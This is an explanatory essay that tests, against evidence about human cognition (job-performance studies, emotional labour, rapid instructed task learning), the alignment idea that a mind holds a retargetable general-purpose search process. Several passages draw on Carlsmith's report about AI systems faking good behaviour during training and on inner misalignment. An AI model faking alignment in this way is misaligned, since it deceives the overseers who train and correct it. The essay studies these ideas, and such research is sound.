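# Human cognition as evidence about retargetable general-purpose search

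## What retargetable search means, and why people are offered as an example

Retargetable general-purpose search is a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. It is "retargetable" because it can serve a different goal when only the goal given to it changes. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, and its proponents offer the human mind as an example. People can work out how to do jobs that nobody trained them for. Some alignment researchers infer from this that the mind contains a general planning process that can take almost any goal, and that AI systems trained on sufficiently varied work will contain one too.

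In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagined engineers with very good tools for reading the internals of a neural network. They would find the network's search process and its internal concept of the aim they want it to have, then point the process at that concept. He argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained towards one aim ends up pursuing another. He also listed the existence of a retargetable search process among the assumptions that could fail. If a system's goals are built into its skills throughout, engineers have no separate search process to redirect.

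### Search in a route planner

A route planner is a simple example of most of the ideas. Its map is a network of junctions joined by roads of known length. Given a start and a destination, the planner returns the shortest path between them. That path is a plan, a sequence of steps that ends at the destination if the driver follows it. Search is the process of finding that path among the many that the map allows. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm. It begins at the start and repeatedly takes the junction nearest the start that it has not yet dealt with. It then works out how far each neighbour is from the start by way of that junction, and it stops when it reaches the destination. The search spreads out in all directions because the algorithm doesn't favour roads that lead towards the destination.

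A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows a search. The A* algorithm adds one to Dijkstra's algorithm. For each junction, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, here the straight-line distance to the destination, and explores the junction with the lowest total first. Suppose two roads leave the start, one to junction B, 10 km away, and one to junction C, 12 km away. B is 30 km from the destination in a straight line, and C is 15 km. Dijkstra's algorithm explores B first because 10 is less than 12. A* explores C first because its total is 27, compared with 40 for B. In the simplest form of retargeting, the driver enters a different destination, and the planner calculates new straight-line distances and runs the same procedure with the same map and heuristic.

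A cached solution is a stored answer that the planner uses without a new search, such as the route to the driver's office. Bast and colleagues describe an extreme case, compressed path databases, which store, for every junction, the first road to take towards every other junction. To answer a request, the planner looks up the first move, goes to the next junction and looks up again, without exploring any other routes. But without compression, the storage needed grows with the square of the number of junctions, so a map with a million junctions needs a trillion entries.

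### Wentworth's definition

Most of this discussion uses the definition that Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, gave in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). It defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The range need not include every possible problem, since handling all of them would be computationally hopeless. The definition doesn't specify how the process works internally. One can check whether a search process is working by comparing the consequences of its plan with the goal.

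He wrote the post partly because many readers had pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. People rarely plan a trip to the grocery store that way. Someone with a full calendar and a dozen shops nearby picks a time first, because time is the tight constraint, and then a shop close to the day's other errands. Then they remember the frozen food and move the trip to the end of the day. A* doesn't compare complete routes either. It finds routes to places along the way, using a heuristic to choose which ones to work on.

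Wentworth cautioned that planning is only one part of general problem solving. A capable problem solver also has to gather information, build and update a model of the situation, and carry out the plan. This matters when testing the idea on people, because a cook who ruins a soufflé may have planned well but misjudged the oven.

Some readers thought the definition was too loose. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that it seems to include matrix inversion, a formula that solves a whole class of curve-fitting problems in one pass. He wanted to keep the word "search" for procedures that propose options and weigh them. The route planner that only looks things up would also qualify. *Searching for Search* discusses a stricter definition, which requires the system to look for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it, but concedes that it is unclear what "search"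 covers outside the textbook examples. Wentworth's looser definition has the advantage that we can apply it to a person without looking into the brain, but for the same reason, showing that a person satisfies it tells us very little about what the brain contains.

### Three claims

The argument from humans makes three claims without separating them. The behavioural claim is that people can competently pursue a very wide range of adopted goals, meaning goals they take on because of an instruction, a job or a decision. The structural claim is that they can do so because one shared component takes the goal as an input. The extension claim is that trained AI systems will have the same kind of component.

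Wentworth's evidence is a colleague's list of assorted work duties, which supports the behavioural claim. In the comments on the retargeting post, he concluded directly from the list that "there's clearly a retargetable search subprocess in there", which is the structural claim.

The gap between the two claims can be seen in a courier firm where every driver knows one district by heart, none can read a map, and a clerk hands each parcel to the driver for its district. The firm can deliver to any address in the city, so the behavioural claim is true of it. The structural claim is false, because nobody in the firm can work out a route in general. The clerk uses the address but does no planning, and the planning that exists is stored in dozens of drivers' separate memories. A customer would discover this only if the firm opened in another town or half the streets were closed.

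Suppose instead that the drivers all use the same method to plan their routes from a map, and that an engineer trains a neural network on millions of their completed routes through the city. The network may learn to reproduce good routes from stored patterns, without an internal planner. In that case, the structural claim holds for the drivers, but the extension claim fails for the network. A network might also develop a general planner even if people have none, for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

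In a comment on the same post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked whether one could retarget the search of an adult human, given tools to read and edit the brain. He expected not, because he thought that learned systems adapt closely to their domains and that search plays a minor role in them. Wentworth answered "basically yes", but said the result would pursue its one target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person. He also granted that most people operate "out of cache" most of the time. They could agree on everything people do at work and still disagree about whether an adult's search could be retargeted.

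### Taking on a goal and caring about it

A translator who agrees to put a boiler manual into Portuguese by Friday has a goal for the rest of the week. She plans around it and may do the job very well, even though she does not care about boilers. Translating the manual is an instrumental goal, one she pursues because it serves another, such as paying the rent. Paying the rent in turn serves her final goals, the things she values for themselves. People take on and drop instrumental goals several times a day, but their final goals seldom change, and hardly ever because somebody asked.

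A search process can call itself to solve subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it might first search for a route to Sacramento. Wentworth pointed out that engineers who wanted to retarget an AI system would want to reset only the "outermost call", the goal that all the subproblems serve. An employer's instruction probably sets a subgoal instead, which the translator adopts as part of larger aims she already had. The ease with which she switches from boilers to insurance contracts is therefore evidence about subgoals. It doesn't show that her deepest concerns are stored separately and could be replaced as easily.

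### Separating goals from skills

Goal–skill separability is the degree to which a goal can change without loss or change of the abilities used to pursue it. Entanglement is the lack of it, and it takes two forms. In allocation entanglement the goal determines how much effort and attention a person spends. In competence entanglement the goal determines how well the person reasons at the same level of effort. If *e*(*g*) is the effort that a goal *g* calls forth, and *C*(*g*, *e*) is how well a person reasons under that goal with effort *e*, then performance is

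*P*(*g*) = *C*(*g*, *e*(*g*)).

Allocation entanglement means that *e* varies with *g*. Competence entanglement means that *C* varies with *g* even when *e* stays fixed.

An accountant might examine the same company's books once for a buyer, who hopes to find them inflated, and once for the seller, who hopes not to. If she spends three hours working for the buyer and one for the seller, and finds more errors for the buyer because of the extra time, her goal has changed her allocation of effort. If she works equally hard for two hours for each and still finds more for the buyer, her goal has changed her competence. The books have to be the same, or a difference in results might only reflect a difference in difficulty. Effort is also hard to observe, since two hours of listless reading look much like two hours of close reading, so an experimenter who measures only time may mistake an allocation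 effect for a competence effect.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards its goal, so a model can have the capabilities a goal requires and fail to use them. Allocation entanglement is the less serious problem for the structural claim, since a planner that works longer on some destinations than on others is still one planner with a slot for the destination. Competence entanglement is more serious because changing the goal also changes the skill.

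In real route planners, separability comes in degrees. To save time, many planners add shortcuts to the map beforehand, which are single links that stand for longer stretches of road. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the planner builds the shortcuts from the layout of the roads alone, then weights every road and shortcut by some measure such as driving time, and only then answers requests. A new destination requires only a new request. If a traveller wants to avoid motorways or to walk, what counts as a good route changes, so the planner has to recalculate the weights, though it can keep the shortcuts. If it skipped the recalculation, it would do just as much computing but return worse routes, which is a small example of competence entanglement.

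In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, part of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a mind can be goal-directed. A mind with clean goal-directedness divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its model of the world, its ability to reason about means, and its other capabilities. If a new goal is put in the slot, the engine pursues it smoothly. In a mind with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, which makes it hard to say which parts are final goals and which are instrumental goals, beliefs or skills. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear about the distinction himself. He treats it as a spectrum and suspects that humans are "somewhere in the middle".

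Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides. If you describe an arbitrary task to a person who has never done it, they will often do a decent job at the first attempt, which suggests some sort of reusable engine for reasoning about means. But people also reach into the cookie jar without having decided to, and a bond trader may do better by instinct than by explicit calculation, with instincts that would misfire in the cryptocurrency market. In his most pointed example, two people equal in intelligence and stamina apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities. Fred cares nothing for animals or money and simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob, however hard he tries, will handle the animals gently and be distracted by horror and disgust. The distraction is a problem of how Bob allocates his attention, while the gentleness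 looks more like an older goal that kept operating after he adopted the new one. As counterexamples to Bob, Carlsmith cites spies who do well inside governments they despise and the many people who are just doing a job for the money.

### What would count as evidence

A straightforward test of the behavioural claim is to give people many different unfamiliar tasks and see how they do early on, before practice can build a habit for each one. A failure counts against the claim only if the person understood the instruction, had the necessary information and could have carried out a good plan, since all of these lie outside the search itself. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AI, where an apparent failure may come from limited capability and behaviour that looks right may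 mask a different objective. They address this by examining the model's internal representations alongside its behaviour.

Success at many tasks cannot establish that people use one shared search process, because a set of separate skills could produce the same success. Stronger evidence would be an injury, or a load on one mental resource, that impaired planning in every kind of task together. An instruction that redirected a skill at once, without practice, while the person kept everything they had learned about their surroundings would also support the claim. It would count against the claim if people reasoned well about one subject and badly about another when the problems had the same logical form, or if they reasoned worse under a new goal with equal effort. Even a part of the mind that every task uses might not be a planner. Every task requires people to be awake, for example, and a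 brain region that only kept instructions in mind or raised effort would also be involved in all of them.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. With people, the intervention is usually mild. The experimenter changes the instruction, keeps the material the same, and watches what else changes. With a trained network, researchers can test the extension claim directly by looking for a component that receives the goal, changing the goal only there, and checking whether competent plans for the new goal follow. The claim would be weaker if only retraining throughout the network could change its goal, or if its competence collapsed on tasks unlike those in its training.

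Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behaviour and in probing for them inside a model, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Experiments on people avoid part of this objection because the experimenter supplies the goal and does not have to infer it from behaviour. But judging whether a participant has adopted that goal, or mainly wants to finish early and be paid, still requires interpretation.

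## The argument from people who do the jobs they are given

Over a couple of years, an employee who goes by the name Benito had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for the web forum LessWrong, ship books abroad in time for Christmas, and work out which of several hundred applicants to take on trial. Wentworth opened his post on general-purpose search with a dozen such duties. By his account Benito did most of them only once and still did a decent job. The argument he built on the list, partly in the post and partly in his exchange with Shah, runs as follows:

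1. People can competently pursue almost any goal that somebody assigns them.
2. The best explanation is that the mind has one search component, which takes the goal as an input.
3. Anyone able to change that input could point the component at a different final goal.
4. So an adult's search could be retargeted, given good enough tools for finding and editing it.

Wentworth himself raised an obvious difficulty with inferring a single component from Benito's versatility. Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps a driver but is useless for moderating an online debate. If each new duty required learning a new set of heuristics from scratch, a general planner would be too slow to be much use.

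He offered two answers. The first is that people can make heuristics on the spot by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring most of its constraints, solving what is left, and using that solution to guide the search on the full problem. The busy shopper who settles on a time before thinking about shops is doing this. Ignoring the walls of a maze likewise gives the straight-line heuristic, because a straight line is then the shortest path. His second answer is that heuristics tend to depend on a person's surroundings much more than on the goal. For someone with little free time, "find a free hour first" is good advice for a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema.

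Wentworth also thought that evolution, like training, favours compact solutions, and that a few general pieces are simpler to specify than many specialised ones. Thane Ruthenis commented on the post that creatures often meet situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that this puts direct pressure on them to be general when failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that this was important. These are reasons to expect a general planner in people, but they don't show that Benito used one when he shipped the books.

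### The exchange with Shah

Shah first doubted that AI systems use retargetable search, and later extended his doubts to people. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he called retargetable search a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He thought the claim should start with a low probability because so little is known about the structure of intelligence, and the arguments for it seemed to him too weak to raise that probability much. He also thought search would take too much computation. A model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the skill lies in coming up with those plans. Changing the goal used to choose among them may achieve little, because they may all suit the old goal.

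Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and reminded him of A*. Shah said he did have A* in mind, and that changing the goal of an A* search would require changing the heuristic too. He expected a powerful system's heuristics to be even more specific to one setting and one goal than today's are. Wentworth answered that relaxation generates the heuristic automatically and that heuristics depend on the environment.

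Shah then distinguished two designs. A system might contain a search subroutine that it calls on each subgoal it formulates. Or the whole system might be one search for one goal. He saw no reason why training would leave the second kind general, since shortcuts that served only that goal would make it faster. At this point he asked his question about retargeting an adult human.

Wentworth answered "basically yes" and cited Benito's duties as evidence. He had in mind the design with a search subroutine, and he took the duties to show that people retarget their search all the time. But he conceded that most people mostly act from cached solutions and that, if pressed, they are unsure what to point their search at.

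Shah then pointed out that if a person or an AI system has a search subroutine, some other part decides what to point it at. He asked whether Wentworth wanted to replace that part with a fixed concept, such as "human values", and, if the system would work as well afterwards, why training had not already done the same with the concept of reward. Wentworth answered that he would reset only the outermost call to the search subroutine. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he expected further problems, such as where in the design the system's concepts would sit. He still thought that search plays only a minor role in learned systems, including people.

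By the end they agreed about what would happen in a mind with the right design, but not about whether people have that design. Wentworth's concession about cached solutions matters because, if people spend most of the working day on habits and stored answers, most of what an observer sees at work is not evidence about search. The evidence has to come from the unfamiliar part of a job, so Benito's list is persuasive to the extent that his duties were unfamiliar.

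Another commenter made Shah's worry more concrete with Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could be given a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But the search is fast because of heuristics that estimate the chances of winning, which would not help with the new goal, and its table of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. The commenter thought people were similar. They can in theory devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are much better at seeking status. On this view, a retargeted person would still plan, but less well. The reply was that pursuing the new goal inefficiently might be good enough, unless the system had to compete with others that were still pursuing the goals they were made for.

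### What job performance shows

If people rely heavily on a general capacity in every job, a test of general reasoning should predict who does well in all kinds of jobs. Psychologists who study hiring have collected data on this for about a century. They report a test's validity, which is the correlation between test scores and later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the test has no predictive value, and 1 would mean it predicts performance perfectly.

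For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. It rests on a study for the US Department of Labor of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, 0.40 for semi-skilled work and 0.23 for completely unskilled work. This pattern is about what one would expect if the tests measured something like the ability to work things out, since a simple job soon becomes habit.

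The figure of 0.51 was probably too high. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who were hired, whose test scores tend to be similar. This makes a test look less useful than it would be among all applicants, so researchers raise the correlation to correct for it. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had raised it far too much. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores among those hired falls to 0.60 of what it was, and the correction multiplies the correlation by 1.67. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested existing staff who had been hired on other grounds, such as an interview. Scores on those other grounds rarely correlate with the test above 0.50, so the correct multiplier is usually below 1.10. An observed correlation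 of 0.20 becomes 0.33 under the old practice and usually less than 0.22 under the new one.

In Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems*, the revised estimates stand beside the old ones:

| Measure | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
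| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Interests | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an even lower corrected validity for mental ability, 0.22. The dispute continues, though. Cucina (2023) argued in a commentary that a low figure leads to several paradoxes, other critics object that the revision does not account for job complexity, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still support the tests for hiring and admissions. The square of a validity is the share of the variation in performance associated with the test score, which is 26% for a validity of 0.51, 10% for 0.31 and 5% for 0.22.

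Even the lowest of these estimates implies a general ability that helps across very different jobs, which is some support for Wentworth. The support is weaker than the old figure seemed to give, and the measures that best predict performance are specific to a job. Neither fact is strong evidence against a shared planner, though, because validity reflects how well a measure predicts differences between workers. Workers might all rely on the same kind of search and differ mainly in their knowledge of the trade, in which case the search would not predict who performs better, even if no one could do the job without it.

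The same data bear more directly on whether people do their assigned jobs competently. Schmidt and Hunter report that the standard deviation of workers' output is 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional ones. If output follows a bell curve, about one manager in six produces roughly half as much as the average manager, or less. These figures are for people who already hold the job, and Schmidt and Hunter note that the differences would be larger if firms hired applicants at random. People can take on a wide range of work, but "do a decent job" covers a lot of variation in performance, especially in the complex jobs where planning should matter most.

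The revision raised the estimate for interests and lowered the one for mental ability. At 0.24, interests are now not far behind mental ability as a predictor of performance. But the standard deviation across settings is 0.25, about as large as the validity itself, and in some settings the relationship is about zero or slightly negative. The estimate also doesn't show why interest helps. A keen gardener may put in more hours than a bored one, which is allocation entanglement, or may notice more in the same hour, which would be competence entanglement. A supervisor's year-end rating combines the two effects.

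### Other explanations for versatility

A person might handle Benito's duties without much general search by drawing on many learned skills. Most adults have already found somewhere to stay at short notice, calmed an angry neighbour and posted a parcel. Finding housing for 13 people would then mean doing a familiar task 13 times. The table gives some support to this explanation, since tests of job knowledge predict performance better than tests of reasoning do. Schmidt and Hunter also report that mental ability is the best available predictor of how much people learn in training and on the job. General ability might therefore improve performance largely by helping people learn skills well before they need them.

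Two findings fit poorly with a pure version of this account. Years of experience predict performance very poorly (0.07), so the stock does not simply grow with time served. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) also report, in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, that validity holds steady across levels of experience, whereas it should shrink if reasoning mattered only until a worker had learned the job. However, quick learners may also keep learning more than slow ones, which would produce the same stability without any search.

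A person with many skills still has to choose among them and combine them. Benito had presumably booked rooms before, but he still needed to decide whether to ring hotels or friends first, and how many people to put in each place. Wentworth could fairly say that this is the search he means. The amount of search depends on how new the combination of skills is. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on the post, suggested judging how general an agent is by whether it produces new heuristics for a new task or keeps reusing a few old ones. There is no record of Benito's work detailed enough to apply this test to him.

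Selection accounts for some of the rest. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that firms typically hire between 30% and 70% of applicants, and people mostly apply for jobs they expect to manage. An employer is also unlikely to keep giving odd duties to someone who does them badly. Benito's list describes a person who had shown that he could cope with such a job, so it is a poor guide to how a randomly chosen person would handle the same duties. The duties are selected too, because managers seldom assign what they think nobody could do.

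Workers also rely on other people for much of their planning. Someone shipping books abroad by Christmas uses a postal service whose staff have worked out the routes, and a website that gives the last posting date for each country. A new employee can ask colleagues how the office did it last year. The commenter who raised Stockfish pointed out that people routinely build technology to do what they cannot do unaided. He saw this as a basic economic activity and expected general AI systems to do the same. In all these cases the person may plan only the last short stretch, joining up solutions that other people found. That is still planning towards an assigned goal, but the range of goals a person can reach this way reflects what their society already knows how to do.

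Selection and outside help weaken the evidence that individuals have a broad capacity, and the structure of that capacity could be explained instead by a stock of skills. Still, an ordinary adult given an odd request usually seems able to think of something sensible to try. Experiments can test this better if the experimenter writes the task, so that participants can't have done it before, and they can't ask a colleague for help.

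### Goals held within limits

Even if Benito has a general search component, his employer has only ever given it subgoals. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) explain why this matters in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, though their main concern there is corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it.

Their example is a person who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she has no cocoa, and if the oven melted or an egg broke while she was out buying some, it would be a disaster. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, and it comes with an unspoken condition that she not ruin anything else the cake needs. A restaurant chef has more such conditions to meet. He wants the restaurant to succeed in the long term, and while he bakes a cake for one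 customer, he doesn't know what the next will order. So he avoids wasting ingredients, leaves the eggs where other chefs will look for them, and keeps the counters clear.

An employee told to ship books by Christmas works like the second cook. He doesn't spend the whole year's budget on couriers or lock his colleagues out of the office to avoid interruptions, and nobody needs to tell him not to. Those limits come from everything else he cares about. Searching for a way to ship the books within all of these limits is easier and much safer than searching for a way to ship them without any. Wentworth proposed resetting the outermost call, which would change the source of the limits along with the goal. This fits his prediction that the edited person would be single-minded, and it means that good conduct at work is no evidence of how such a person would behave.

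Wentworth could rescue part of the argument with a proposal he makes with Lorell. They ask whether a mind needs a special kind of top-level goal, since a general-purpose mind must be able to handle instrumental goals anyway. If people's deepest goals were the same kind of thing as their instrumental goals, a search component that accepts new instrumental goals would presumably accept a new top-level goal too, and the human evidence would carry over. But they propose this as a natural structure for a general mind and a safer design for AI, and give no evidence that people are made that way. Taking a job doesn't change a person's deepest goals, though illnesses and drugs that alter what a person wants come closer to doing so.

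### Working for aims that belong to somebody else

People do less well at a goal if someone imposes it without giving a reason. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite results on performance targets. In Latham's experiments people worked as well towards a target he assigned as towards one they had helped to set, while in Erez's they did worse with the assigned target. The two designed experiments together to find out why, with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party, and published them in 1988. The main cause turned out to be that Latham had given people a reason for the target, while Erez had simply told them what it was. When people were given a reason, they did about as well with an assigned target as with one they had helped to set.

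This supports the claim that people can apply their abilities to a goal set by someone else, at least on the short, simple tasks that such experiments use. It also shows that the experimenter's written goal is only part of what the person receives. Given the same target, one person may try to meet it while another tries to get through the session without trouble.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students questions from an intelligence test and offered some of them money for each correct answer. Students offered a tiny sum per answer did worse than those offered nothing extra, while a larger sum improved results. All the students had the same questions and the same stated goal of answering them correctly. Most likely, those offered a tiny sum saw the task as a badly paid job rather than a favour, and tried less hard. That would be allocation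 entanglement, which leaves a general planner intact. But nobody measured effort directly, so the students may instead have tried equally hard and reasoned less well.

Bob, Carlsmith's imagined animal lover on a factory farm, is a harder case because he does try. Carlsmith says that Bob's capabilities and values are "in some sense mixed together", since his compassion belongs to both. Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that might feign good behaviour, and he uses the story to suggest that a system doing a task for ulterior reasons may not do it as well as one that wants to do it for its own sake. If people had a clean goal slot and a separate engine, Bob and Fred should do equally well, apart from the little thought Bob spends on his reasons for being there.

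Unlike Bob, Carlsmith's counterexamples are real kinds of people. Besides the spies and those who work for the wages, he mentions donors who take hedge fund jobs to give the money away. These people show that a conflict of values need not ruin performance, but they are a selected group. A spy who cannot hide his contempt doesn't last, and someone revolted by finance seldom joins a hedge fund. To learn how much such a conflict harms the average person's performance, one would want to study workers who all have to act against their feelings, including those who are bad at it.

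Service jobs come close to this. Sociologists and psychologists call it emotional labour when a job requires a worker to show feelings, such as a flight attendant's warmth towards a rude passenger. In surface acting, workers put on the expression without changing what they feel. In deep acting, they try to bring about the feeling itself, perhaps by imagining that the passenger is afraid of flying. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe pooled three decades of studies in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (2011). Surface acting was associated with strain, lower job satisfaction and slightly worse performance. Deep acting was associated with more convincing displays and more satisfied customers, and had little connection with strain.

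So most people can serve a display goal that their feelings oppose, and on average their performance suffers only a little. But those who do it better tend to bring their feelings into line with the job, which a person with a cleanly separate goal slot would not need to do. The studies are mostly correlational, and unhappy workers may simply have more to hide. The studies also don't establish what causes the loss in performance. Watching one's own face takes attention away from the customer, much as disgust distracts Bob from his work, and a loss caused this way would again be a matter of allocation. When Bob is gentle with the animals, his old value shapes the skilled movement itself, and that has no obvious counterpart in these studies.

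## How people carry out a new task after hearing the instructions once

Almost every psychology experiment begins with someone explaining an unfamiliar task to a volunteer, who then does it. Researchers call the ability to perform a new task correctly from instructions, without trial and error, rapid instructed task learning. These tasks are certain to be new to the people doing them, unlike Benito's duties, and researchers can watch the first attempts.

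A person has to understand the instructions, assemble a task set, and then perform the first trial. A task set is the configuration of attention, rules and responses that the task needs. Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, studied this process with instructions only three items long. In one task, the items SWEET, SAME and LEFT INDEX told participants to decide whether each of two objects was sweet, and to press a key with the left index finger if the answer was the same for both. If the answers differed, participants pressed with the left middle finger.

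Suppose a participant has practised that task and two others, LOUD–JUST ONE–RIGHT INDEX and GREEN–SECOND–RIGHT MIDDLE. She then sees a new combination, SWEET–JUST ONE–RIGHT MIDDLE. She understands it by recalling what each item stands for. She assembles the task set by linking the rules in order, so that her two judgements about sweetness feed into the JUST ONE rule and the result determines which finger of her right hand she uses. She also has to ignore whether the objects are loud or green. On the first trial she sees "grape" and then "leaf". Only the grape is sweet, so she presses with her right middle finger. For "grape" and "apple" she would use her right index finger, because both are sweet.

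### Sixty-four tasks from twelve rules

The design comes from Cole, Bagic and colleagues (2010), in *Prefrontal Dynamics Underlying Rapid Instructed Task Learning Reverse with Practice*. It has four rules for judging objects, four for combining the two judgments and four for choosing a finger, which combine into 64 tasks. In the 2011 study, each participant practised four of the tasks for two hours, with 90 trials of each. Every rule occurred in exactly one practised task. Up to a week later, in a brain scanner, participants did those four tasks and the 60 they had never seen. The three instructions appeared one after another for 0.8 seconds each, and three trials followed after a short pause. Participants did only three trials of each new task, too few for a habit to form.

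Participants got 92% of trials right on the new tasks and 93% on the practised ones. Guessing between two fingers would have given 50%. The 92% is an average over all three trials. A technical fault lost the main group's practice records, so the figures for first trials come from a separate group of 28 people, who had less time to prepare and respond. They got 58% of first trials right on the tasks they were about to practise. After practice, they did 13 percentage points better on the first trials of new combinations.

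The gain only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). Practice also teaches people the pace and layout of an experiment, though Cole and colleagues left out the first task each person practised to reduce this effect. The 58% matters as much as the 92%, because people who had read a short instruction in plain words did little better than guess under time pressure. They carried out new combinations well only after using each part in another combination.

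### When one of the rules is new

Suppose the experimenter keeps the words "grape" and "apple" but replaces SWEET with EVEN, a rule that almost nobody has practised. EVEN is true of a word if the positions of its letters in the alphabet add up to an even number. The letters of "grape" give 7 + 18 + 1 + 16 + 5 = 47, and those of "apple" give 1 + 16 + 16 + 12 + 5 = 50. EVEN is therefore false of "grape" and true of "apple", so under EVEN–SAME–LEFT INDEX the participant should press with her left middle finger. Anyone who can spell and add could work this out with a pencil and a minute. In the scanner, where the second word followed the first within a second, almost everybody would fail. The participant can still build the rule out of older skills, but applying it takes a series of small steps, whereas she can judge sweetness at a glance.

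Other rules have no such chain. A person told to press left if two glasses of wine are both corked may never have learned to tell whether wine is corked. She understands the goal and would know what to do if she knew whether each glass was corked, but she can't tell, and no instruction can give her that skill.

People can also work out some rules from examples. Zheng, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network*, taught Dutch speakers 30 made-up words such as "good-kla", which meant "bad". After a word, the syllable "kla" reversed the meaning, and before a word it meant a young version of the thing. Nobody told the participants these rules. Most of them could later interpret words they had never seen, such as "short-kla" for "long", but four of the 43 failed to learn the rules. Even the successful learners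 were attaching a new syllable to an operation they already knew, such as finding an opposite.

The form of a task can become familiar too, even when its content is always new. In *Learning the Abstract General Task Structure in a Rapidly Changing Task Content*, Pereg, Harpaz and colleagues (2021) gave people a long series of tiny tasks, each with two new rules about which key to press for which stimulus. Participants could not reuse the rules, but they still responded faster as the experiment went on, which the researchers attribute to learning the general structure. *A One-Shot Shift from Explore to Exploit in Monkey Prefrontal Cortex* uses the term "variable binding" for attaching new items to roles in a structure the learner already knows, which makes learning from a single example possible. The roles never change in Cole's design, where an object rule always feeds a combining rule, which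 always feeds a finger rule.

These experiments support a limited version of the behavioural claim. People can switch almost at once to any of a large number of tasks, provided that the parts are mostly familiar and fit together in a familiar way. The tasks last a few seconds and need hardly any planning. Cole's participants receive the steps in the instruction, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people can work out the steps from a goal, as Wentworth's general-purpose search does.

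The results show that people don't rely only on stored routines for whole tasks, since nobody had one for the 60 new tasks. But 12 separate skills and some way of connecting them would be enough for all 64. Evidence about how people connect the skills has to come from studies of the brain.

### Finding the rules in brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, at thousands of points in the brain. Cole and colleagues used these measurements from the lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer side of the frontal lobes, to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns. They trained it only on the four practised tasks, then tested whether it could tell which of the four combining rules (SAME, JUST ONE, SECOND or NOT SECOND) a participant was using in a new task. It was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.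 Using activity on the left side of the brain during the instructions, before any objects had appeared, it was right 29% of the time, so people seem to start assembling the task set before the first trial.

These accuracies are low, and the sample was only 14 people. Above-chance accuracy means that activity in a region differs between rules, but the brain might not use that difference. Later work, reviewed in Badre's *Cognitive Control* (2024), makes this less likely because it linked the strength of such patterns to how well people performed. A stronger result from the 2011 study is that the pattern for a rule carried over from practised tasks to new combinations. The practised tasks had no rules in common, so participants could have combined the rules of each one into a single routine during their two hours of practice. Cole and colleagues suggest that people keep rules in a reusable form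 in case they need them elsewhere.

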